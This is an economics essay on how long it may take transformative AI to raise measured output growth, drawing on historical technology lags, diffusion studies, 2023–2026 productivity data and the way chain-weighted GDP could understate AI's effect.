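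Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Their estimate is compatible with Moll and Imas's verdict, because the acceleration could come after 2041.

### Short lags and endless ones

The lag is shortest if AI can do physical as well as cognitive work, costs much less than the people it replaces, and arrives when firms can quickly build more of it. Automated research shortens the time from partial to nearly complete automation, but it shortens the lag itself only if factories and adoption keep up.

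A permanent weak link makes the lag harder to predict. If people always do half of all tasks and σ is 0.5, AI can raise output fourfold at most, apart from the effects of capital and new ideas. That is enough for a little over five years of 30% growth. If the same gain is spread evenly over 15 years, growth never rises above 10%. The lag to 30% growth is then infinite, because growth never reaches that threshold even after AI has had its full effect. If people keep only 10% of tasks, the possible gain is enough for more than 17 years of 30% growth, so even slow adoption could take growth past the threshold.

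There may never be a last weak link. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines master increasingly complex ones. If enough of the economy's work lies in tasks of unlimited complexity, people always have something left to do. How quickly people's share of the work shrinks then matters more than whether it reaches zero.

An AI that could do half of all tasks at almost no cost might meet Cotra's definition of TAI, because using it wherever it was profitable might double the economy within four years. In practice, firms might take 15 years to adopt it, and growth might peak at 10%.

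Jones points out that although weak links slow the benefits of AI, they may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can break the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering may do little for growth while people still do everything else, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This supports Kokotajlo's argument that the point of no return could come well before output accelerates.

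## How long earlier technologies took to raise output

Growth models show what could delay faster growth, but not for how long. Steam, electricity and computers give some idea, since each took decades to go from its first useful version to its largest effect on productivity. For much of that time, though, engineers were still making the technology good enough to be worth adopting.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that British steam engines did not supply as much power as water wheels until 1830, when they made up about 1.5% of the country's capital.

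Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker, counting both the extra steam capital per worker and the resources saved as steam power got cheaper. Steam added 0.01 percentage points a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850, and a peak of 0.38 from 1850 to 1870. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years, while the published version of the paper, Crafts (2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The two figures roughly match the start and end of the peak period.

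Watt's engine ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power remained cheaper for many businesses. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £13.4 in 1850 and £8.0 in 1870. Cornish tin mines had used efficient high-pressure engines since early in the century, but they were not economical in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s.

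Railways supplied about two-thirds of steam's contribution at its peak. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of Britain's GDP. Britain could evidently build quickly once steam had a use that attracted investors.

### The electric factory

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). Around 1900, steam engines still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. Electric motors provided just over half of this capacity by 1919 and 78% by 1929.

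*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Paul David had already used this history in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

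In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that ran below the ceiling of each floor, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft stopped every machine in the room.

Factory owners first used electricity to replace the engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft (group drive). They could remove the shafts altogether only with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories, because the walls no longer had to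 support heavy shafting. They could also alter one section without stopping the rest. Devine considers these improvements more important than the energy that electric motors saved.

Most owners waited because their old plants still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity was also expensive until regional utilities cut their real prices between about 1914 and 1917. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new plants designed for unit drive.

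Manufacturers also changed how they employed people. Stoppages were costly in an electrified plant, so reliable, long-serving workers became more valuable. Meanwhile, the end of mass immigration from Europe had helped to raise industrial wages, relative to other prices, by 50–70% in a decade. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and fewer workers left. David and Wright therefore attribute the surge in productivity to electricity and the new labour market together. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests causes that affected all of manufacturing but doesn't show how much each contributed.

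The effect on the whole economy was smaller. Total factor productivity rose 76% over the decade in manufacturing but only about 22%, or 2% a year, in the private economy as a whole.

### Computers

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth revived in the second half of the 1990s. Crafts reports estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for US businesses outside farming. These estimates count both investment in computing and telecoms equipment and efficiency gains in producing it.

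| Annual growth | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.36% | 1.54% | 2.43% |
| Contribution of computing and telecoms (percentage points) | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |

After 1995 this contribution rose by 0.92 percentage points, slightly more than the total rise in productivity growth. Much of the increase came from more efficient computer manufacturing, so the faster productivity growth doesn't show that every office had learned to use computers well.

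The first microprocessor-based computer dates from 1973, 23 years before the revival began. Counting from 1951, when companies were already selling computers, the lag is 45 years. By another standard there was hardly any lag, because even in 1974–90 computing added more to annual productivity growth than steam did at its peak. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, argues that computing's contribution was relatively large before 1995. In the later paper, Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people had expected so much.

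### Choosing the starting date

| | First useful version | Wide use | Strongest productivity growth | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769 | 1830: level with water power | 1850–70 | About 80 years |
| Electricity, US | 1882 | 1919: half of factory power | 1919–29 | About 40 years |
| Microcomputers, US | 1973 | Mid-1990s: about half of workers use a computer | 1996–2001 | About 23 years |

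The lag roughly halves from each technology to the next, and another halving would make AI's lag about 12 years. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the pattern disappears if the computer's lag is counted from 1951.

These figures also overstate the lag that matters for transformative AI (TAI), at least under Cotra's definition. Using Watt's engine wherever it was profitable would not have changed Britain much, because water was often cheaper. The steam engine that could raise growth noticeably was the high-pressure engine with a Lancashire boiler, and its lag was roughly 10 to 30 years. Similarly, electricity's lag was less than a decade if measured from around 1917, when power became cheap. Most of the 80 years for steam, and much of the 40 for electricity, went into improving the technology and making it cheaper. For AI, the equivalent years come before the capability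 date.

This correction can go too far. Cheap electricity raised productivity quickly in the 1920s partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to use motors in factories. If TAI arrived before firms had comparable experience, they would still have to gain it.

The earlier technologies also raised growth by much less than the projected explosion would. At their peaks, steam added less than half a percentage point to annual growth in output per worker, and computing added less than two. None brought growth close to 30%, so there is no historical example of the lag needed for the conversion. A technology with much larger expected profits would attract investment faster, as the railways did, but 30% growth would also require far more building.

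### Adoption across countries

Larger samples can show whether these three cases are unusual. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Records of when a country first used a technology are often missing, so they inferred the date from the shape of the usage curve. Use tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country whose curve is flattening rapidly probably started recently. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to 1788, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

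The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. The published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) puts the average at 45. These estimates are rough. Of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, 394 gave impossible results, such as adoption more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn based their findings on the 836 that were plausible and precise. Later studies of more technologies found similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) gives 41 years for 31.

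Subtracting 45 years from a growth date on this basis would be a mistake. The average gives a small, poor country as much weight as the United States, which adopted most technologies much sooner, even though world output depends mainly on large economies. The measured lag also ends when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before it raises output there. The first problem overstates the lag and the second understates it, and they may not cancel out.

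Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country had been shrinking for two centuries, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. Fink and colleagues estimate lags of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. If the lag kept falling by 4.3 years a decade after the personal computer, it would reach zero for technologies invented around 2006, but Comin and Hobijn point out that the trend cannot continue forever.

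Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of dates. The lag for 4G starts at its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, and the data include everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The 37-year lag for electric cars starts with a General Motors prototype in 1973, and the 56-year lag for solar power starts with the first silicon cell in 1954. Even so, the dates alone probably don't explain the contrast between digital technologies and those that need new equipment.

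### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business costs money before it pays off, and this can distort productivity statistics in both directions. *The Productivity J-Curve*, a 2021 paper by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, analyses the problem. New general-purpose technologies require firms to redesign processes, retrain staff and develop new products. National accounts record the wages and other costs of this work but miss much of the intangible capital it creates.

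Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a day. It assigns ten of them to redesign the work around AI, and output falls to 90. Recorded productivity drops by 10%, although those ten people are making something useful. A year later they return to production and the firm makes 120 units a day. Recorded productivity is now a third above its low point but only 20% above its original level. Part of that 20% is a return on the redesign, which nobody counted as capital. On a chart, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

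Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangible investment related to computer hardware and software would make US total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. If output were understated by as much, an economy growing at 3% a year would take five years to grow by that amount, while one growing at 30% would take about seven months. The J-curve could therefore hide a modest gain from AI for years, but it could hide explosive growth for long only if unmeasured investment grew explosively too.

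### Subtracting the lag from 2037

Kokotajlo's date of 2037 for TAI allows no time for deployment. If 2037 is when the projected growth arrives, AI capable of producing it would have to exist by 2032 if deployment takes five years, by 2022 if it takes 15, and by 1997 if it takes 40, as it did for electricity.

The last date is absurd. The second can't be right either, because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would not have made the world economy double in three or four years no matter how widely people had used it. If no system available at the end of 2026 could do so either, a growth date of 2037 implies a lag of at most about ten years.

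So either AI will raise growth much sooner after its first useful version than electricity did, or 2037 is too early. The subtraction isn't enough to determine which. But someone confident that the lag will be at least 20 years should expect growth to take off no earlier than about 2047.

Later growth dates leave more time for a technology to raise output. The table uses Davidson's median dates for 30% growth, first with Roodman's original model and then with more realistic starting rates.

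| Growth date | 5-year lag | 15-year lag | 40-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 (Kokotajlo's doubling) | 2032 | 2022 | 1997 |
| 2043 (original model) | 2038 | 2028 | 2003 |
| 2075 (starting from 3.5%) | 2070 | 2060 | 2035 |
| 2110 (starting from 2%) | 2105 | 2095 | 2070 |

If growth takes off in 2075, 40 years after TAI, then TAI arrives in 2035. A takeoff in 2037 with a lag of a few years puts TAI at nearly the same date, so two forecasters could agree about when TAI will arrive while disagreeing by almost four decades about when growth will take off.

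### Why AI might spread faster

AI reaches users over networks and devices that already exist. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, telegraphs and cars took around four decades to reach countries around the world, whereas ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) note in *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* that a smartphone app can spread without anyone first building roads, railways or power stations.

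Firms adopting AI avoid the main obstacle that factories faced in switching to electricity. An owner in 1905 had to scrap a working plant to get the full benefit of electric motors, but a law firm can use a new AI system on the computers it already has. Replacing one model with a better one is easier still. If firms have already reorganised around weaker AI by the time TAI arrives, much of the slow work will be done, so the lag for TAI could be much shorter than the lag for AI as a whole.

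AI may also help with its own adoption. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, suggest a new way of organising the work and teach employees to use it, whereas a dynamo could not redesign a factory or train its workers. More capable systems can do more of this, so past lags may be a poor guide to how long the most capable ones will take to raise output.

### Why it might not

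Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for a long lag in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate advances in AI methods from developing useful products, deciding to adopt them, and making the wider changes that let an economy benefit. They argue that methods can advance quickly while the later stages move only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. They cite the electrification of factories as a precedent and expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades.

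They are also sceptical of comparisons that show AI spreading faster than earlier technologies. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Trying a free chatbot is also a much smaller commitment than buying a personal computer was in the 1980s. WIPO's comparison has a similar weakness, because it counts every country with any users.

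Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital has to know how often a system fails and who is liable when it does before it can let the system treat patients unsupervised. Some of that evidence comes only from careful use in the real world, which greater intelligence can't entirely replace. According to WIPO, genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval. Governments can shorten such delays. Modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approvals.

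Physical work is another obstacle. Robots, power plants and factories are more like electric cars and solar panels than 4G, and 30% growth would require enormous numbers of them. AI could speed up their design and construction, but owners of existing plants would face the same choice as factory owners in 1905, unless the new equipment was so much better that scrapping the old equipment was immediately profitable.

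The disagreement is largely about whether people will continue to carry out the changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for AI that existing firms adopt as a tool, because those firms have to change their habits, contracts and staffing. It is weaker for AI that can run a company, since a new firm could organise itself around AI from the first day and take customers from slower rivals. Such a firm would still need permits, buildings and buyers who trusted it.

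Forty years looks too long for AI that meets Cotra's definition, because much of electricity's 40 years went into improvements that such AI would already have. A lag of a few years is plausible for work done on computers. For the physical half of the economy, a more natural starting point is roughly the 10 to 30 years that followed the Lancashire boiler, though AI could shorten that lag. Even if TAI arrived in 2032, world growth could reach 26% by 2037 only if the physical economy changed nearly as fast as software.

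## AI capability and recorded output, 2023 to 2026

Historians measured the productivity lags for steam and electricity long after they had ended. AI's lag hasn't ended, so anyone can compare the latest systems with the latest output figures. By late 2026, AI had proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, while US output per hour was growing no faster than its average rate since 2019.

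### What AI can do, and where it falls short

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

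Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at its developer, Anthropic, in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). In the third quarter, each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

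Epoch AI got weaker results when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Measured against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings.

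One reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof, so nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the result. An employer who receives a flawed research report, however, has to pay a person to find the flaw. Some of what looks like slow adoption therefore happens because the technology isn't good enough yet, as when Watt's engine burned too much coal for most mills.

### Output and productivity

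US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The BEA's first estimate was 3.4%. An annual rate is how much GDP would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued. The average since 1947 is 3.1%, according to the economist James Hamilton in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Growth varies considerably from quarter to quarter. It was 2.2% in the second quarter and 0.2% at the end of 2025, according to a chart in Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

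Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better indicator of AI's effect than GDP, which also rises when more people work. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the year to that quarter it rose 2.1%, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In March, BLS (2026) had revised its estimate of average growth over the current business cycle, which began in late 2019, from 2.0% to 2.2%. Growth in the latest year, when AI was at its most capable, was therefore close to the average for the cycle.

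The most thorough assessment so far is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues, published in November 2026. It concludes that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but the paper dates most of the change to before the spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), which is too early for AI to have caused it.

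The timing does not rule out that the original causes have faded and AI now sustains part of the faster growth. Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so they could not assess the second half of the year. They think large and lasting productivity effects are likely in the future.

Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, published in the Kansas City Fed's bulletin, find that industries that have adopted more AI have had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explains little of the pickup since late 2022. A few industries account for most of the pickup. The industries with the weakest contributions make up about 64% of the economy's value added and together contribute nothing on balance. If AI were already transforming office work in general, the gains would probably be spread across more industries.

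### How much firms use AI

Many people use AI at work, but not for much of the day. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. According to the Federal Reserve staff paper, adoption is growing rapidly among firms, but most use AI lightly or not at all. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026) in February, governor Michael Barr cited a McKinsey finding that most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots. Some had abandoned their trials.

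Goldman Sachs found that AI raised productivity by about 30% in two specific uses but found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*. Both findings can be true, because a programmer who writes code 30% faster may still wait just as long for someone to review it, and coding may take up only part of the programmer's week.

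Korinek and colleagues' starting figures for mid-2026 imply that people use AI for about 1.4% of all tasks (a tenth of the time on 14% of them). By a rough calculation, if AI made people 35% more productive at those tasks, as in the modest scenario, total output would rise by less than half a per cent, or about 0.1 percentage points a year over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to mid-2026.

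An effect that small would be very hard to find in the statistics. The March revision raised average productivity growth by 0.2 points, twice the size of that effect, because the bureau had lowered its estimates of hours worked. The lack of a visible effect is therefore roughly what one should expect at the present level of use.

Recorded output could understate the gain because it omits the work firms put into reorganising (the J-curve), and GDP excludes some of the benefit of free services. The figures above can be explained without either effect.

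### The information sector

The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, is a likely place to find any productivity gains from AI. Output per worker there grew by 13.70% from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy, according to *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

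The sector's growth averaged 7.68% a year from 2010 to 2026, so only about six percentage points of the latest figure are unusual. The sector employs 1.8% of workers, and in the data behind the blog's chart, each produces about four times as much as the average worker, which makes the sector roughly 7% of the economy. Six extra points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to growth in output per worker across the economy. That would be a noticeable contribution, so it matters whether AI is the cause.

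There are several other possible explanations. The sector includes data centres, which have expensive equipment and few staff. When a company opens one and rents out the computing power, the sector's output per worker rises even if nobody does their job any better. It also includes software companies, and according to the staff paper, firms producing AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. In both cases the sector grows by selling AI or the computing power for it, rather than by using AI to get more done.

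Output per worker also rises when companies lay people off for any reason while sales hold up. Twelve months is also a short period for judging a sector whose growth varies from year to year.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by other Federal Reserve staff, sorts industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. The most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services) appears to have faster productivity growth than the others. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time, so the difference is not new. A widening gap would be better evidence of an effect from AI, though even that could have other causes. The most convincing comparison would be between similar firms in the same industry that differ in how heavily they use AI.

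### Growth from building data centres

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because GDP includes investment. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports, because the other categories include spending on goods made abroad.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $600 million on imported chips. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $600 million, so GDP rises by $400 million during construction, before the data centre runs any programs.

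Spending like this raises growth only while it keeps increasing. If net spending on data centres rises from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth that year, but almost nothing the next year if it stays at 2%. Any further boost has to come from how people use the data centres.

The Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, also separates present spending from later productivity. According to Schneider (2026) in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, he said in November that the buildout was raising demand and inflation and that productivity gains might come "in the future", but he gave no date for them.

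The investment boom is large. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the first estimate for the third quarter, with information processing equipment up 37.4% and software up 9.6%, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). A category's contribution to GDP growth is its growth rate multiplied by its share of GDP, so a category that makes up 1% of GDP and grows by 37.4% contributes about 0.37 percentage points.

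The national accounts have no separate category for AI, so economists have to choose which categories to count. Soto and colleagues add the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and related equipment. They adjust for trade in computers and parts, but give it less weight because some imported computers go to households instead of firms. By this measure, AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to early 2026, but in quarters when imports rose sharply, they offset much of the investment. The method is approximate because power facilities also serve ordinary factories and much software has nothing to do with AI.

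The economist Menzie Chinn made a similar calculation for the third quarter of 2026 from the BEA's revised data in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted. On these figures, the equipment boom contributed almost nothing on balance to that quarter's 4.3% growth. The calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic work and would make the total positive.

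Estimates that seem to conflict often measure different parts of this sum. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His figure includes imports, which must be subtracted to get the contribution from American production.

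At the other extreme, analysts at Euler calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off US growth in the third quarter. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported this in *Imports of AI equipment cut US GDP growth by 1.5 points in the third quarter* (2026, in Russian) and concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back. But growth would not have been 5.8% without those imports, because the same chips also raised investment or stocks of unsold goods, which roughly cancels the subtraction. Firms made some of the purchases early to avoid a 15% tariff due on 4 December.

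The boom also displaces other building. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter as data centres crowded out home building. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points out that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, partly because builders in some areas can't find workers. He also thinks AI has lifted consumption, since people whose shares have gone up spend more. That effect also comes from expectations about AI rather than from its use.

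Imports do not affect gross world product. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Virginia counts as production in Taiwan, so world output includes the full value of the buildout. World growth has still not picked up.

### Would GDP already show it?

In 2020, Kokotajlo rejected the argument that transformative AI (TAI) can't be near because GDP would already show it. There is now more evidence about this argument, which has two premises: that AI has not visibly raised growth, and that it would have done so by now if TAI were only a few years off.

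The first premise is largely correct, at least for growth that comes from using AI. The second requires gains in AI capability to raise output quickly, and recent experience counts against that. Between 2023 and 2026 AI improved enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but productivity growth barely changed, so the productivity figures reflected almost none of the progress in AI research.

On the median path of Davidson's takeoff model, growth is about 3%, as it is now, about ten years before full automation of cognitive tasks. But that path assumes no deployment lag. If growth reflected the AI of five years earlier, it would still be about 3% five years before full automation, and with a longer lag, full automation could be even closer.

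The argument has some force. Slow growth would be more surprising if TAI were near than if it were far away, because weaker systems should by then be useful to many firms. For example, someone might put the chance of TAI within five years at 50%, and the probability that growth would look as it does now at 70% if TAI were that close and 95% if it were not. The growth figures should then lower their estimate from 50% to about 42%. These inputs are invented, but the estimate would fall a lot only for someone who had been confident that growth would rise well before TAI.

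Because most firms use AI lightly, the figures showing a small effect mainly measure how much firms use it. If most firms had rebuilt their work around AI and still gained little, that would be good evidence that today's systems are a long way from transforming the economy. Epoch AI's test is more direct evidence about the systems themselves, and it suggests that they still lack something.

### The shortest lag the data allow

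A lag that has not ended can still have a known minimum. If a patient in a medical trial is alive after four years, doctors know that survival is at least four years. For AI, the minimum is the time from the capability chosen as the starting point to September 2026, when the latest output figures end.

| Starting point | Date | Time covered by output data |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT released | November 2022 | 3 years 10 months |
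| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | August 2026 | About one month |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | None |

Useful generative AI can exist for more than three and a half years without clearly affecting aggregate productivity. This rules out a very short lag between release and a clear productivity effect for a technology like the first ChatGPT, used as firms have used it. It doesn't establish a minimum lag for the systems of late 2026, because the statistics hardly cover them.

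The record from 2023 to 2026 doesn't set a minimum lag between the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) and its effect on recorded output. No existing system has been shown to meet Cotra's standard for TAI, so that lag can't be measured yet. A system that could run whole projects without supervision might spread faster than a chatbot that needs constant checking.

The figures help show whether faster growth or the most capable AI will come first. If the IMF's forecast for 2027 is roughly right and AI that can do all cognitive work arrives that year, it will have arrived before growth reached 10%. The longer growth stays near 3% while AI capability advances, the less likely weaker AI is to speed up the economy first.

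### A long delay or a small effect

The same figures are consistent with two very different futures. AI may eventually raise output per hour by 30%, with only 2% of that gain realized so far, or by 1%, with 60% of the gain realized. Output per hour is 0.6% higher today in both cases, so growth forecasters can't tell from the present level of productivity which future is coming.

Forecasts of AI's eventual effect on productivity differ widely. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, which would make output 1% higher by 2036, according to the bank BMO. Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and in early 2026 they lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points.

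The data exclude a large effect that began immediately. If AI had added 1.1 points a year since ChatGPT's release, output per hour would now be about 4% higher than without it, which is hard to reconcile with the small effects that the Federal Reserve's economists find. Anthropic's estimate is still consistent with the data because it describes the effect as adoption spreads. The budget office's figure implies a gain of about 0.4% so far if the effect started at the same time, which is too small to detect. None of these estimates is close to 30% growth, but they concern generative AI roughly like today's, not TAI.

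The difficulty remains when researchers study industries instead of the whole economy. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) have to assume something about the delay to estimate AI's effect. They find in their main model that AI raises productivity and saves on other inputs, but the result is less robust when they make different choices about timing.

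The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reports that two well-known measures don't yet provide strong evidence of a new era, but that the signals are mixed much as they were in the early 1990s, before the computer-driven surge. This resemblance is a reason not to dismiss a later acceleration, but it is weak evidence that one is coming, because signals may also have been mixed at times when no surge followed.

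More intensive use would help distinguish the two futures. Suppose AI still affected 14% of tasks, but people used it for half their time on those tasks instead of a tenth. If it made them 35% more productive, output would rise by roughly 2%, mostly in the industries most exposed to AI. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between those industries and the rest. If use deepened that much and no gap appeared, a small effect would be the better explanation. Even then, the result would apply to the systems firms had been using, which would be several years old by the time the data were in.

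## What GDP statistics would miss

Slow adoption is one reason AI has had little visible effect on output so far. Even after wide adoption, GDP statistics could miss much of the change, because real GDP combines many kinds of goods into one figure, and goods that become very cheap count for little in it.

### How statisticians build real GDP

Statisticians divide what people spend on each category of goods by a price index for that category to get a quantity. To add quantities of computers to quantities of haircuts, they weight each by its price, so they have to choose which year's prices to use.

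Until 1996, US statisticians valued output at the prices of a single base year, and the growth rate depended heavily on which year they chose. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the US economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Much of the difference comes from computers, because computing power was so expensive in 1970 that the extra computers of 1998 add enormously to output when valued at 1970 prices.

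The United States now uses chain weighting, which keeps updating the prices. Statisticians calculate growth between two years twice, once at the first year's prices and once at the second year's. They multiply the two growth factors, take the square root, and link the results from year to year. When prices and quantities change gradually, the result is close to a weighted average:

real GDP growth ≈ sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

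If people spend 5% of their money on a good and its quantity grows by 10%, it adds half a percentage point to growth.

### A tenfold increase that fades

A hypothetical economy spends $10 on AI services and $90 on everything else. The next year it produces ten times as many AI services, but their price falls by 95%, so spending on them drops to $5. Nothing else changes.

| | Output in year 1 | Output in year 2 | Growth |
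|---|---|---|---|
| At year 1 prices | $100 | $190 | 90% |
| At year 2 prices | $90.50 | $95 | 5% |
| Chain-weighted | | | 41% |

Even the chained figure depends on how often statisticians update the prices. If the change happened steadily through the year and they updated every quarter, growth would be about 20%.

Suppose the same thing happens every year. AI services keep growing tenfold, but chained growth falls from 41% to 23%, then 12%, then 6%, because people spend a shrinking share of their money on them. After four years the economy produces 10,000 times as many AI services as it did at the start. Total output is then about 1,000 times higher at the original prices, 0.7% higher at the latest prices, and 107% higher with chain weights. Even if this continued forever, chained output would never exceed about 2.2 times its original level.

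The result depends on the share of spending shrinking, and so far spending on AI has been rising. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the price of running AI models at a given level of performance falls by about 94% a year. US spending on AI computing still rose by 142% in 2025. The paper compares AI to computer chips, which kept a modest and fairly stable share of GDP for decades while their performance soared.

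### Wentworth on smooth growth

US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, although the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) argues that this is because real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. If so, smooth GDP growth would be almost no evidence about whether AI will advance smoothly. He argues that GDP would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it using prices from after the jump.

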